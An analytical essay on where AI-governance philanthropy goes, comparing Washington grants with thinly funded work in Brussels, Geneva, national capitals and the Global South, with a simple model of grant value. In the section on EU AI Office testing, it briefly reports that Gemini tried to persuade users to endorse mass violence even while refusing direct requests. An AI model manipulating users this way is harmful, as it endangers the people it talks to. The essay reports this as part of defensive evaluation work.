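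The Council on Foundations recommends equivalency for general support and long relationships, and supervision for one-off grants or for groups that can't easily produce their financial history. A new European think tank may therefore find it easier to get money for a project than for general support.

Both options take time, though neither takes a standard number of weeks. The Council calls equivalency "a lengthy and sometimes difficult process", with most of the work at the start. Supervision is quicker to begin but can last for years. For example, Good Ventures' return lists reports from Compassion in World Farming on its cages grant in March of 2022, 2023 and 2024. Repeat grants can be easier. NGOsource makes equivalency findings for American donors and, according to its *About* page, charges less and asks for less information when it already has an organisation on file.

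These costs could deter a busy grantmaker from making a small award, and Coefficient Giving warned foreign applicants about possible delays. But Good Ventures handled such grants routinely. In the year to June 2023, it supervised spending by groups in France, Peru and Taiwan, among others. It apparently treated many other foreign grantees as equivalent to public charities, including the Berlin think tank Stiftung Neue Verantwortung, which it paid $100,961 for research on AI talent and semiconductors.

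A donor can also avoid the checks by paying an American charity. Good Ventures paid $769,680 to the US branch of Effective Ventures for Longview's AI policy work, almost certainly its project with the OECD. GovAI has had its own US charity since 2024. The legal checks may have discouraged some small grants to new groups, but they are a poor explanation for a difference of tens of millions of dollars between Washington and everywhere else.

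### Press scrutiny

Most of the critical coverage that might have made Open Philanthropy wary of European politics came too late to explain its focus on Washington. The articles about Britain appeared in 2023, and the main one about the EU's AI Office appeared in March 2026, when the funder had already been spending little in Brussels for years.

Hostile coverage also probably doesn't explain the funder's focus on Washington, because scrutiny was at least as intense there as elsewhere. The White House's David Sacks attacked the funder in 2025, the same year it made some of its largest American grants.

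Press attention more plausibly affected what the funder was willing to disclose, and it may have hidden American grants as well as foreign ones.

### Too few staff, and most of the specialists in Washington

The funder has complained about a shortage of staff throughout this period. In 2021 Muehlhauser gave related reasons why it was hard to spend money well on AI governance: few people shared his long-term concerns, there was little agreement on which goals were worth pursuing, and it was difficult to design research that would settle the matter. *Announcing Open Philanthropy’s AI governance and policy RFP* (July 2024) invited proposals from anyone, anywhere, but warned that the funder might have to pause if it lacked the staff to assess them. By spring 2026 Coefficient Giving said its biggest constraint was people, not funding. Each grantmaker working on catastrophic risks was responsible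 for more than $10 million a year on average.

A shortage of staff can favour Washington if grants there are larger or if staff already know the people involved. Both probably applied to Trevor Levin, who covered the EU without being an expert on it and later recommended far larger American grants. An overworked grantmaker can give far more money by renewing support for an established American institution than by getting to know several small groups in Brussels. The funder has never said that this guided its choices.

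The move away from the open call and towards gaps that staff identify themselves may strengthen the effect. Staff have to notice a gap before they can fill it, and they need to know someone who could lead the new organisation. People who work in Washington will probably notice more of what is missing there. However, Muehlhauser's *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* gives examples of missing projects that are not tied to any capital, including a credible scorecard for AI companies, more independent auditors, and technology for verifying that parties to an agreement are keeping it, which could be valuable for a treaty.

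Recent hiring has been mainly for Washington. The spring 2026 advertisement was for US policy specialists (preferably based in the city), generalist grantmakers, and a Mandarin speaker to support cooperation with China, including through the International Dialogues on AI Safety. It included no specialist post for Europe or the UN, although the generalists could cover them. A former British civil servant who had worked on policy for AI data centres joined the international team that May, according to Coefficient Giving's *Ed Williams*.

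That summer Caleb Watney began recruiting the founding members of his US policy team. Coefficient Giving's *Multiple roles, U.S. AI Policy and Public Policy* required them to work in person at the Washington office. These jobs can't explain grants made years earlier, but they make a continued focus on Washington likely. Coefficient Giving expects each new grantmaker on the team to allocate tens of millions of dollars a year. If three of them allocated $20 million each, their grants in one year would equal all the published governance grants to American organisations from 2023 to 2025.

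## Which work outside Washington is thinly funded, and who else pays for it?

Work on catastrophic AI risk is most thinly funded in Geneva, the capitals of EU member states, Africa and Latin America, where public lists show only one or two significant donors. Brussels has more donors, but some groups there depend heavily on one foundation or on savings. US–China dialogue is better funded, with at least four donors.

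A short list of Open Philanthropy grants doesn't prove a shortage, because the work may be cheap or other donors may be paying for it. A field is thinly funded if at least one of these is true:

- It has so few funders that losing one would force large cuts.
- Its organisations have a short runway, meaning that their money would soon run out without new grants.
- Funders turn away credible projects for lack of money.

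Rejections are the hardest to check, because funders seldom publish them and a rejected project may simply have been weak.

Open Philanthropy also didn't cause every shortage. It could have caused one by dropping a group it had supported, or by leading other donors to think their money wasn't needed. But if neither it nor anyone else ever funded the work, donors as a whole left the shortage.

### The other funders

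The Survival and Flourishing Fund mainly distributes money from Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian co-founder of Skype. Its evaluators estimate how useful each extra dollar would be to each applicant, and Tallinn decides how much weight to give each evaluator. The fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists $34.3 million in recommended grants. About 86% of that money was for AI, according to *SFF 2025 funding by cause area*. At least nine of the recipients work wholly or partly on AI governance outside US domestic policy, and their share came to about $4.1 million, or 12% of the total.

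All but $60,000 of GovAI's $756,000 was a matching pledge, which Tallinn would pay only if other donors gave too. The fund uses these pledges partly to make recipients less dependent on any single donor.

Longview, the London adviser that handled Open Philanthropy's OECD project, directed over $50 million in 2025, according to Longview Philanthropy's *Join 2000 people donating through the ECF*. That total includes funding for work on nuclear weapons. Longview also runs a small public fund, the Emerging Challenges Fund, to which 2,171 people gave $1.5 million that year. It sends reports on its private funds only to their donors, so some of its sensitive grants are probably as hard to see as Open Philanthropy's.

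Macroscopic Ventures, a Swiss nonprofit, gave an estimated $30 million for AI safety in 2025 and planned to give $100 million in 2026. It focuses on AI misuse, the welfare of AI systems and cooperation between advanced systems. It is unknown how much of its money reaches governance work outside the US.

Founders Pledge's fund for global catastrophic risks received $8.3 million in 2025 but granted only $1.7 million. It still had $7.5 million that December, according to Founders Pledge's *2025 Impact Report*. Donations had been strong late in the year, and the fund planned to spend most of the balance in the following quarters. A lack of money therefore did not limit this fund's grants in early 2026.

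| Funder | Overall scale | Known grants for work outside US domestic policy |
|---|---|---|
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $34.3m recommended in 2025 | GovAI $756,000; Oxford China Policy Lab $719,000; Centre for Long-Term Resilience $565,000; Simon Institute $400,000 |
| Longview | Over $50m directed in 2025 | Six EU groups $733,000; Centre for Long-Term Resilience $150,000; Pacific Forum $50,000 (all 2024) |
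| Macroscopic | About $30m for AI safety in 2025 | Unknown |
| Founders Pledge | $1.7m from its catastrophic-risks fund in 2025 | AI dialogues $640,000 (2025); tests for the EU AI Office $700,000 (2026); Centre for Long-Term Resilience $100,000 (2026) |
| Future of Life Institute | No comparable figure | Talos Network $129,000 |
| European AI & Society Fund | €3.5m in new grants in 2024 | Rights and social justice work across Europe |
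| European Commission | One tender of about €9m in 2025 | Safety tests of large AI models |

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience in London has the broadest support of the groups in the table. Open Philanthropy is by far its largest known donor, at about $1.7 million a year, but three others have given it six-figure sums since 2024. The grant from Founders Pledge pays for polling and press work to defend the UK's AI Security Institute. Its report *Our Frontier AI Grantmaking in the First Half of 2026* (2026) describes the institute as politically vulnerable. Few groups in continental Europe have as many donors.

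### Geneva after the FTX collapse

In 2022 groups working on catastrophic risk briefly had a second very large donor, the FTX Future Fund, a philanthropic arm of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. The fund's team resigned on 10 November 2022 as the exchange collapsed. They wrote that the fund would probably be unable to honour many of its committed grants, as Reynolds reported in *Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried’s charity FTX Future Fund have quit* (2022).

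The Simon Institute in Geneva had received $820,000 from the Future Fund by July 2022, according to the EA Forum. That was more than twice what the Survival and Flourishing Fund had given it. When the Future Fund collapsed, the institute lost its largest known donor less than two years after opening. It is unclear whether all of the money had arrived by then, or whether the institute had to return any.

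Open Philanthropy's grant of $1.46 million came 17 months later and partly filled the gap another donor had left in Geneva. FTX's collapse may also help explain why people thought money had moved to Washington after 2022, since groups abroad lost grants they were expecting from FTX just before Open Philanthropy's payments to RAND began to grow. This is only a guess, because there seems to be no public breakdown of the Future Fund's grants by region.

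The institute still has few funders. The Survival and Flourishing Fund gave it $364,000 in 2024 and $400,000 in 2025, while Open Philanthropy's grant averaged about $730,000 a year until it ended around April 2026. Unless Open Philanthropy renewed the grant, the institute has lost roughly two-thirds of its known annual income.

Tallinn's evaluators don't seem to have thought the Simon Institute was short of money in 2025. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025) lists what they would support with another $5 million or $15 million after that year's round, and the institute is not on the list. They may have considered $400,000 enough, or any increase may have been too small to list. But the institute still had Open Philanthropy's grant when they evaluated it.

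### A proposal that nobody has funded

A far more ambitious plan for international governance appears to have found no donor. Harris and Deb (2024), in *Philanthropy’s Urgent Opportunity to Create the Interim International AI Institution*, proposed that philanthropists set up a temporary international body without waiting for governments to agree on a permanent one. They estimated it would need tens of millions of dollars for its first three years, and 50 to 60 experts working full time in one place. The UN could take it over after those three years, or sooner.

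The experts would help governments anywhere draft AI laws quickly and try to make those laws compatible. They would also coordinate the many bodies that write technical standards, and support research in the public interest. As a precedent, Harris and Deb cited Ted Turner's $1 billion gift to the UN in 1997, when the United States was withholding its dues. The UN made sure its own officials controlled how the money was used.

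The budget is plausible for staff. For sixty experts over three years, $30 million comes to about $167,000 per expert per year, including travel and meetings. It would not cover another of their suggestions, a global version of a planned American programme to give researchers access to computing power.

Legitimacy is a harder problem. Harris and Deb acknowledged that philanthropic wealth is always political and that the body would eventually need a democratic mandate. A group of experts paid by a few American billionaires would struggle to persuade China or India that it was neutral, even if its advice was good.

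The UN's new scientific panel and annual dialogue do some of the work that Harris and Deb described, but neither helps parliaments write laws, so much of that work is still undone. Open Philanthropy is no more responsible for this than any other foundation. It had funded another project at the Canadian think tank that published the proposal, but much of the case for the proposed body is based on harms outside Open Philanthropy's priorities, such as discrimination and fake sexual images.

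### Brussels and the national capitals

Some funding for work in Brussels has come only in an emergency. In 2024 Longview's public fund gave $733,000 to six civil society organisations that had been invited to help draft the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models. That was equal to nearly three-quarters of the total of Open Philanthropy's published grants for EU policy. Longview said that it could pay quickly and that the groups needed a variety of donors to remain credibly independent. Without the money, some of them might have had too few staff to take part in the drafting.

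Other groups have large budgets but uncertain futures. The Centre for Future Generations spent €7.28 million in 2025 on AI and three other areas of technology, but its income was only €5.58 million, so it took €1.7 million from reserves. The centre says it planned this, but it can't keep drawing on reserves indefinitely. Two foundations provided its seed funding, and it now wants a wider range of donors and plans to stay at its present size.

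A small grant can pay for useful work in Brussels. The centre's AI team also sought money on Manifund to develop a forecasting dashboard and hold workshops with EU policymakers. The ACX Grants programme gave $30,000, which covered most of one analyst's salary for four months. In that time the team tested more than 40 policy options against five scenarios for how AI might develop. It published the 20 that did well in all five and briefed officials from the Commission and national governments.

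Talos Network expected previous donors to cover about 80% of its €2.5 million budget for 2026 and wanted the other €500,000 from new ones. It first sought €200,000, reserved for placements in European government institutions, where its reliance on one American donor had been an obstacle. At Talos Network's prices, that would pay for ten six-month junior placements or four year-long senior ones.

More money from Coefficient Giving would not have solved this. The $129,000 from the Future of Life Institute is worth more than half of the €200,000. It helps with institutions that object to a single funder, but it also comes from the United States, so it doesn't help with those that object to American money. The Survival and Flourishing Fund gave Talos $123,000 in 2024, and Tallinn, its main funder, is European, but Talos is not on the fund's 2025 list.

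It is also uncertain how much the source of the money matters. Talos listed this as an open question, and said early evidence suggested that the source mattered but did not decide every placement. If Talos is right, it is the clearest example of a gap that Coefficient Giving's dominance helped create. But without Coefficient Giving, the fellowship might have been too small to have this problem, or might not have existed.

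National capitals have even fewer visible donors. The Survival and Flourishing Fund gave $48,000 to CeSIA, a French organisation, in 2024 and recommended $311,000 for SaferAI, also in France, in 2025. Founders Pledge gave $301,600 to Future Matters, a nonprofit in Berlin, but that grant pays for coordination among about 130 organisations in the US and internationally, not for work on German policy. Many national authorities are behind in preparing to enforce the AI Act, so there is work to do, but few donors seem to have looked for people to do it.

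### Philanthropists and the AI Office's tests

The EU AI Office needs outside help to test companies' models. In the first half of 2026, Founders Pledge directed $700,000 to two nonprofits that were developing tests to help the Office check whether AI systems manipulate people. FAR.AI got $500,000 for work with a consortium, and Apart Research got $200,000 for a six-month task force to produce measures the Office could use once its enforcement powers began in August.

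FAR.AI had already shown that such tests can change what a company does. It found that Google's Gemini would try to persuade users to endorse mass violence, even when it refused a direct request to do so. After FAR.AI told Google, the company built its own tests, and Gemini's compliance on those topics fell by more than 50 percentage points. This account comes from Founders Pledge, which was funding FAR.AI and had good reason to stress its success.

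FAR.AI secured over $30 million in commitments in 2025, with Coefficient Giving among its main supporters, according to *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026). Its funding gap was for one urgent European task. An organisation's total budget is a poor guide to whether a particular field is thinly funded, because its existing grants may not cover work in that field.

The Commission pays for tests too. In 2025 it put out a tender worth about €9 million for testing the safety of large AI models in six areas, and organisations could bid for each area separately. The tender was worth nearly ten times Open Philanthropy's published grants for EU policy.

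Small nonprofits have trouble winning such contracts. One procurement adviser complained in 2025 that AI safety groups were not applying, and that the usual consultancies won by default because they knew the paperwork. The adviser's company helps organisations bid, so it had an interest in encouraging more of them to apply. Still, a donor could do a lot of good by paying for someone to prepare a bid, since a grant of a few tens of thousands of euros might bring in a contract worth far more.

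Public contracts can't fully replace donations. A government pays for specified work, and is unlikely to pay a group to campaign for stricter laws or criticise how it enforces existing ones. Some groups also limit how much public money they accept to protect their independence. The Centre for Future Generations, for example, does not accept governments as its main funders.

Public bodies also have tight budgets. Meta reportedly offered one AI researcher a pay package of €190 million, and LawAI (2026) pointed out that the EU AI Office, the UK's AI Security Institute and their American counterpart each had a smaller annual budget. The American body had only about $10 million. When budgets are this small, a philanthropic grant can speed up a regulator's work, but it also gives donors some say in which risks the regulator can test for first.

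### Why money for AI and society is not a substitute

European groups that work on AI and human rights have a much wider base of donors. The European AI & Society Fund has pooled money from 20 foundations and awarded €13.6 million since 2020, according to its *About Us* page. In 2025 it supported 60 organisations and 14 fellows in 27 countries. More than half of its grantees that year were social and environmental justice organisations, according to its annual report.

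Little of this money could replace a grant for work on catastrophic risk. A group funded to challenge a biased welfare algorithm in court cannot spend the money on checking whether a model would help someone make a virus. The two kinds of work require different skills, and the donors chose the fund because they care about rights and fairness. One of the fund's newer programmes, worth €2 million, covers data centres, jobs and young people's lives.

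The two fields do overlap in their work on putting the AI Act into practice. People in both want an AI Office that can enforce the law, technical standards that companies haven't written to suit themselves, and honest reporting of incidents. For example, Algorithm Audit, a grantee of the European AI & Society Fund, has led work on a Dutch technical standard. Talos has also used its mostly American funding to place fellows at the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Center for Democracy and Technology, which both work on rights and have grants from the fund.

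Some evaluators who care most about fairness also support work on catastrophic risk. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 round included three people chosen to assess applications with fairness in mind. They recommended $1.8 million in total, including $318,000 for GovAI.

The rights groups don't have plentiful funding either. When the European AI & Society Fund considered renewing one set of grants, it received proposals from 24 grantees and chose 14, according to its *€1.8 million to sustain 14 public interest organisations redirecting AI*. It had already judged all 24 worth funding once, so the ten it turned down are better evidence of unmet need than rejected new applicants would be. If such a fund also had to fund work on catastrophic risk, it would have to turn down more of these groups.

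### China, and the rest of the world

Talks between American and Chinese experts have attracted a range of donors, though each grant is small. Besides Open Philanthropy's $1.17 million for the Safe AI Forum, the Survival and Flourishing Fund gave the Forum $580,000 in 2024. In 2025 Founders Pledge made three grants for US–China work on AI:

- $200,000 to INHR, for talks on advanced AI and on the overlap between AI and biology
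- $140,000 to the Institute for Security and Technology, to plan talks that would appeal to the Trump administration
- $50,000 for Brookings and the Hoover Institution to brief American officials on their own dialogues

Longview has also paid for discussions between the two countries on AI and arms control. Losing one donor wouldn't end the field, but it might end an individual dialogue. The Safe AI Forum is not on the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 list, perhaps because it didn't apply.

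Donors had given much less attention to China's neighbours. Japan, South Korea and Taiwan make many of the chips and machines on which advanced AI depends, but had no standing forum with the US on AI's risks, according to Founders Pledge. It gave $250,000 to the Center for a New American Security in 2025 to start one. Open Philanthropy did not cause this gap, and may have made it easier for another donor to fill by funding other work at the same think tank.

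Very little visible funding goes to work on catastrophic AI risk in Africa and Latin America, and only a little more in much of Asia. In 2025 the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $369,000 for ILINA, a research programme in Nairobi, and $336,000 for the Singapore AI Safety Hub. Together these made up about 2% of the round. No group in the round is obviously Latin American. Open Philanthropy gave $110,000 to a Spanish-speaking research group that works partly on the region, but the published record shows no other grant of this kind.

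These regions clearly have few funders, but it is much harder to tell whether those funders have turned away good projects. Grantmakers tend to find people through institutions they already know, and few of those institutions are in Lagos or São Paulo. A lack of strong applications could therefore mean either that few people there do this work or that those who do have never met a grantmaker.

### Did Open Philanthropy cause the shortages?

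Open Philanthropy probably caused few of these shortages by withdrawing. The Simon Institute is the most likely case, and even that is unconfirmed. There is also little sign that Open Philanthropy's size deterred other donors. The philanthropists who declined most of the recommendations from Muehlhauser's team at least knew that the recommended groups wanted money.

The shortage may be no worse abroad than in the United States. The Survival and Flourishing Fund lists how its evaluators would spend another $15 million. About $1.5 million would go to six of the nine organisations outside US domestic policy, and a little more might go to two others, whose grants would pass through a charity that handles money for several groups. That is roughly a tenth of the extra money, slightly less than their share of the actual round. The evaluators thought these groups could use more, but they saw at least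 as much unmet need elsewhere, including $840,000 for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an American advocacy group.

Longview also named US policy advocacy as an underfunded priority in 2025. But both funders could judge only the projects they knew about, which is a much more serious limitation for work in Nairobi than for work in Washington.

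## Is a grant outside Washington worth as much as one inside it?

A grant outside Washington can be worth more than one inside it. The US government has more power over the leading AI companies than any other government, but the effect of another $1 million also depends on how open each government is to persuasion and how much other donors already spend there. On rough assumptions, a grant in Brussels does more than one in Washington if European rules change how companies behave outside Europe, though there is little public evidence so far that they do.

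### The case for Washington

Most of the leading AI companies are based in the United States, so American law can cover every stage of their work, including training a model and using it internally before release. A foreign government can usually act only when a company offers a product in its territory, and its heaviest penalty is to ban the product. A ban may achieve nothing if the danger comes from a system that a company uses only for its own research.

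International agreements don't avoid this problem, because one without the United States would miss most of the systems it was meant to control. One reader took an essay by the policy analyst Anton Leicht to argue that international AI regulation without the US is nearly pointless. Leicht replied that it was still worth other countries trying to attract a leading company, but he doubted they had the data centres and energy to keep it competitive. He told another reader that useful international frameworks still needed a lot of work, and that many of the solutions would probably be deals between two countries.

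Some people who plan projects in this field would put training for US policy first, then the EU, the UK, and finally international organisations. They think international progress is hard because an effective agreement would have to include China. They allow for exceptions, such as improving the OECD's database of AI incidents.

Chatham House gives several reasons why agreement is hard. The US has no incentive to accept international limits on its companies when it could regulate them at home, and it currently prefers not to regulate them at all. China can't accept inspections that would give outsiders access to its companies' confidential models and training methods. Many other countries care more about getting American or Chinese technology than about strict rules. Chatham House thinks lasting rules may come only after a crisis, when governments have more to lose from doing nothing than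 from cooperating.

This analysis supports the view that Washington matters most, but suggests that money spent there may achieve little for now. It may underestimate small steps, since the US and China agreed in 2026 to hold regular talks and tell each other about incidents. However, neither country has announced a limit on its own companies that the other could verify.

In *Network architecture for global AI policy*, Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues (2025) drew a more hopeful conclusion from the same deadlock. They described cooperation between the US and China as "tentative and narrow", and thought that broad limits on military AI would need both countries. But they argued against putting one central body in charge. They preferred many overlapping groups of governments, standards bodies and experts, so that work could continue when one group failed. On this view, a grant for work with the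 OECD can be useful without a global treaty. But according to Chatham House, no international body has yet made substantial progress on governing AI. Overlapping groups would also offer little protection if none of them could enforce anything.

### The case for other capitals

The EU can already enforce binding rules on the most capable models, but it has few people to do so. The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff just before these powers took effect (Stan 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). One more good engineer would matter more there than in a large American agency.

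The circle of outside experts is also small, as Markus Anderljung's role in drafting the code of practice suggests. Uuk noted that by November 2026 Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher on extreme risks, chaired the scientific panel set up under the AI Act, with Nicolas Moës as vice-chair.

But Chatham House cites reports that the digital industry's spending on lobbying in Brussels rose by more than 50% in four years, to $175 million in 2025. An extra expert may therefore have very little influence in a fight over a new law, even if they have a lot inside the AI Office.

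Britain's main advantage is its ability to test models. The government committed £100 million over two years when it announced the AI Security Institute. Companies usually sell much the same model everywhere, so if testers in London find a flaw, the fix can protect users in other countries too. However, the institute relies on companies to give it access voluntarily. A $1 million grant would add less than 1% to the institute's original budget, so a donor would probably achieve more by paying for a particular test that it lacks.

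Grants abroad could also protect a donor against a US government that is hostile to regulation. European rules matter most when the US has none, so a donor who funds work in both places depends less on the result of an American election. That protection fails if the same US government can pressure Europe into weakening its rules.

### How European rules could spread

The legal scholar Anu Bradford coined the term "Brussels effect" for the way EU rules spread to other countries. *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (Siegmann and Anderljung, 2022) applied her idea to AI while the AI Act was still a proposal. Anderljung worked at GovAI.

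They explain that a company facing new EU rules has two choices to make. It must decide whether to stay in the EU market and, if it stays, whether to sell its EU version everywhere or make a separate version for other countries. In simplified form, it will sell the EU version everywhere if

profit abroad from the EU version > profit abroad from a separate version − cost of keeping two versions.

Suppose a company would earn $490 million outside the EU with its EU version and $500 million with a less restricted one. Selling the less restricted version is worthwhile only if keeping two versions costs less than the extra $10 million. If it costs $25 million, the company sells the EU version everywhere, but if it costs $4 million, Americans get a different product from Europeans. The fixed cost of meeting the EU's rules doesn't affect this choice, because the company has already paid it to stay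 in Europe.

The effect can fail for several reasons:

- The EU market is too small to justify the cost of the rules, so companies leave it.
- Other countries' rules are already as strict, or conflict with the EU's.
- The EU lacks the skill or staff to write good rules and enforce them.
- Customers abroad prefer a cheaper or more capable version that doesn't meet the rules.
- Keeping two versions is cheap.

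Siegmann and Anderljung expected rules requiring companies to tell people they are dealing with AI to have only a weak effect outside the EU, because a company can easily add a notice for Europeans alone. A change made early in development, such as in how a company trains a model, is much harder to confine to one region. They therefore thought the EU's rules might influence some general-purpose models elsewhere, even though the original proposal had no special duties for them.

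The final Act's duties on these models fit the theory fairly well. If Europeans and Americans use the same model, a company can't easily test it for only one group. But the company can send a report to the Commission without telling any other government what is in it.

Rules can also spread when other governments copy them. Governments may admire the EU's approach, adopt it through international bodies or want to trade more easily with Europe. Companies that already follow EU rules may also lobby for similar ones at home, so that local rivals face the same costs, but Siegmann and Anderljung found only one EU regulation that had clearly spread this way. They thought California was much more likely than the US federal government to copy the AI Act.

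The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, has had uneven results. One study found that 58% of popular websites gave Americans two of the law's main rights, to have their data deleted and to move it elsewhere. But a 2021 report found that 98% of the major cases referred to Ireland, where many large technology companies have their European headquarters, were still unresolved.

### Did companies change what they do?

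Most leading Western developers signed the EU's code of practice. The European Commission lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI among the signatories. Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, claiming that the code restricts innovation (Kroet, 2025), but it still has to obey the Act. None of the main Chinese developers is on the list.

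Signing was in the companies' interest. According to AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety*, regulators presume that companies following the code are meeting their duties under the Act. Bertuzzi (2025) wrote in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that signatories could also expect less scrutiny and smaller fines.

The safety chapter requires companies to decide in advance how much risk is acceptable, keep each model's risk below that level and document how they do it. AI Frontiers noted that one of the two main documents resembles the safety policies that leading companies already had. The code is valuable because it makes it harder for them to drop those policies quietly, but a signature alone doesn't show that a company began doing anything new, in Europe or elsewhere.

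The broadest evidence comes from the Thomson Reuters Foundation, which studied disclosures from 2,973 companies around the world. Of the firms that mentioned the AI Act, 47% had their headquarters outside the EU, according to Euronews (2026). The foundation called this a visible Brussels effect, though not yet a broad one. That conclusion is too generous, because the Act applies to foreign companies that sell AI in Europe, and they have good reason to mention it even if they treat customers elsewhere as before.

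Some American companies have deliberately kept the effects of EU digital rules inside Europe by redesigning only their European services or making separate versions for Europe, according to The Brussels Times' *Is the EU AI Act reviving the Brussels Effect?*. Siegmann and Anderljung's model predicts this response when separate versions are cheap to make.

EU rules may have affected how OpenAI labels AI-generated content outside the EU. OpenAI was among the more than 180 organisations that first signed a separate EU code on labelling, and Gao reported that it has extended its hidden marks to audio. A company that builds such marks into its product might well use them everywhere, but Gao didn't say whether OpenAI does, or whether EU rules were the reason.

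Safety reports could spread beyond Europe more easily. Christoph pointed out in *The EU's Real AI Leverage* (2026) that a company writing its first report under the code could prepare it for Europe alone or in a form that other regulators could also use. If companies choose the second option, other governments could ask for the same report at little extra cost.

California now has AI transparency rules somewhat like the EU's. MoFo Tech's *AI Trends for 2026*, a law firm publication, calls the resemblance "striking" and treats it as a return of the Brussels effect. One of the rules requires companion chatbots to disclose that they aren't human if a reasonable person might be misled. But California already had a bot disclosure law when Siegmann and Anderljung wrote, and they warned that it might deserve more credit for such rules than the EU does.

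There seems to be no public case of a leading company changing how it trains or releases a model outside Europe because of the AI Act. Chatham House also concludes that the Brussels effect has yet to appear in AI. It may still be early to judge, because the Commission has had its enforcement powers for only four months.

### American pressure on Europe

Bertuzzi reported that the US administration had accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign the code. Chatham House lists fear of an American backlash among the reasons for the EU's shift from safety towards competitiveness. It also warns that the code is vulnerable to political pressure because it is not binding.

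Pressure from Washington has had mixed results. The EU postponed its rules for high-risk systems but not those for general-purpose models, and the AI Office has begun to question American companies. There is no sign yet that the office has fined a company or restricted a model, and either step would be a much harder test of whether Europe can withstand the pressure.

After the US midterm elections in November 2026, the EU renewed its push for a global agreement on AI. It hoped that a weakened President Trump would find it harder to resist, according to a Financial Times report that Uuk summarised. The Commission is working through the G7, the G20 and the UN. Several European nonprofits want EU leaders to back Canada's proposal for an international Technology Stability Board for AI. Even European officials who want global rules are therefore watching American politics closely, which supports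 the case for grants in Washington.

### What happened to American law

Congress has kept states free to regulate AI but has not agreed on its own rules. In July 2025 senators voted to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*.

California then passed SB 53, which requires developers of the largest models to produce safety frameworks, report incidents and protect whistleblowers, as Brookings explains. It covers developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model with at least 10^26 arithmetic operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million face stricter rules, according to METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. The EU's computing threshold for its strictest duties is ten times lower, at 10^25 operations.

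California's SB 53 complicates the case for Washington, because if the leading companies must obey American law first, a donor can reach them through California too. But the state's options are limited. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* compared state bills up to June 2026 and found that the strictest had failed, while more modest ones that matched what companies already did had become law.

The federal government can also undermine state laws. In July 2026 the Trump administration criticised Colorado's law against algorithmic discrimination, which the state had already repealed (Sequeira, 2026, *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*). A month later the Justice Department supported xAI's challenge to Minnesota's ban on AI tools that generate nude images of people (Constantin, 2026, *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*).

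A judge refused to suspend the Minnesota law, mainly because xAI had waited about three months to sue and had not shown irreparable harm. The ruling therefore doesn't settle whether such laws are constitutional. The company appealed, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*. Neither state's law concerns catastrophic risk, but a state law that does could face the same opposition.

Congress has considered replacing state rules on advanced models with national ones. A draft House bill from June 2026 would have required large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks, and barred states from regulating model development for three years (Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*). In July, two Republicans introduced the FRONTIER Act with some Democratic support. It would require independent audits and incident reports under a single national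 standard (Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026).

Neither proposal got far before the elections. By late September the only AI measure Congress could plausibly pass in time was a weak one on electricity costs, according to News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026).

Democrats then won both chambers, partly because voters were worried about AI and data centres. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, wrote that many members of the new Congress want strict rules but would have to get them past a presidential veto. He works for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, and hopes the result will be light regulation. He is probably right that the veto is an obstacle, because overriding it takes two-thirds of both chambers.

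Washington therefore has a reasonable chance of passing a modest law in 2027 and a poor chance of passing a strict one. Even a modest law could matter a great deal, because it might bring independent audits to the whole country or mainly stop California from going further.

### The next $1 million

A simple calculation can compare grants in Washington and Brussels. Every number in it is an assumption chosen for illustration. It starts with the chance that $1 million would change an important decision if nobody else were paying for similar work. Dividing by the number of millions already there allows for the best opportunities having gone to earlier donors. Multiplying by the size of the effect gives the expected value:

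value = (chance ÷ millions already there) × size of effect.

Suppose the starting chance of a good decision is 10% in both Washington and Brussels. A good decision is worth 100 units in Washington and 25 in Brussels, because the EU has less control over American companies. Donors already spend $40 million a year in Washington and $4 million in Brussels.

- Washington: (10% ÷ 40) × 100 = 0.25 units
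- Brussels: (10% ÷ 4) × 25 = 0.625 units

On these assumptions, a grant in Brussels is worth two and a half times as much as one in Washington, even though Washington's decision matters four times as much. The next table shows how the result changes when each assumption is changed separately.

| Change to the assumptions | Washington | Brussels | Better grant |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.63 | Brussels |
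| EU rules have no effect abroad, so a decision there is worth 5 units | 0.25 | 0.13 | Washington |
| The threat of a veto cuts Washington's chance to 2% | 0.05 | 0.63 | Brussels |
| A political opening raises Washington's chance to 40% | 1.00 | 0.63 | Washington |
| Donors already spend $20 million in Brussels | 0.25 | 0.13 | Washington |
| Earlier spending makes no difference | 10.00 | 2.50 | Washington |

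The result depends mostly on how much money is already there, which differs tenfold between the two capitals. The size of the effect differs only fourfold, and the starting chance is the same. If the chances are equal, a grant in Washington is worth more only when the decision there matters more than ten times as much.

The real funding gap could be larger than ten to one. In its published 2024–2025 grants with a clear target, Open Philanthropy gave almost fifty times as much for influencing the US government as for influencing the EU. Including other donors and unpublished grants could make the gap much smaller or larger.

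A lack of money makes a grant more valuable only if there is a good organisation to fund. If only two organisations in a capital can do the work and both have enough money, another $1 million may achieve little, however few donors there are. The formula also leaves out the chance of doing harm. A badly designed European rule might lead companies to withhold their safest models from Europe, and a weak American law might replace stronger state laws.

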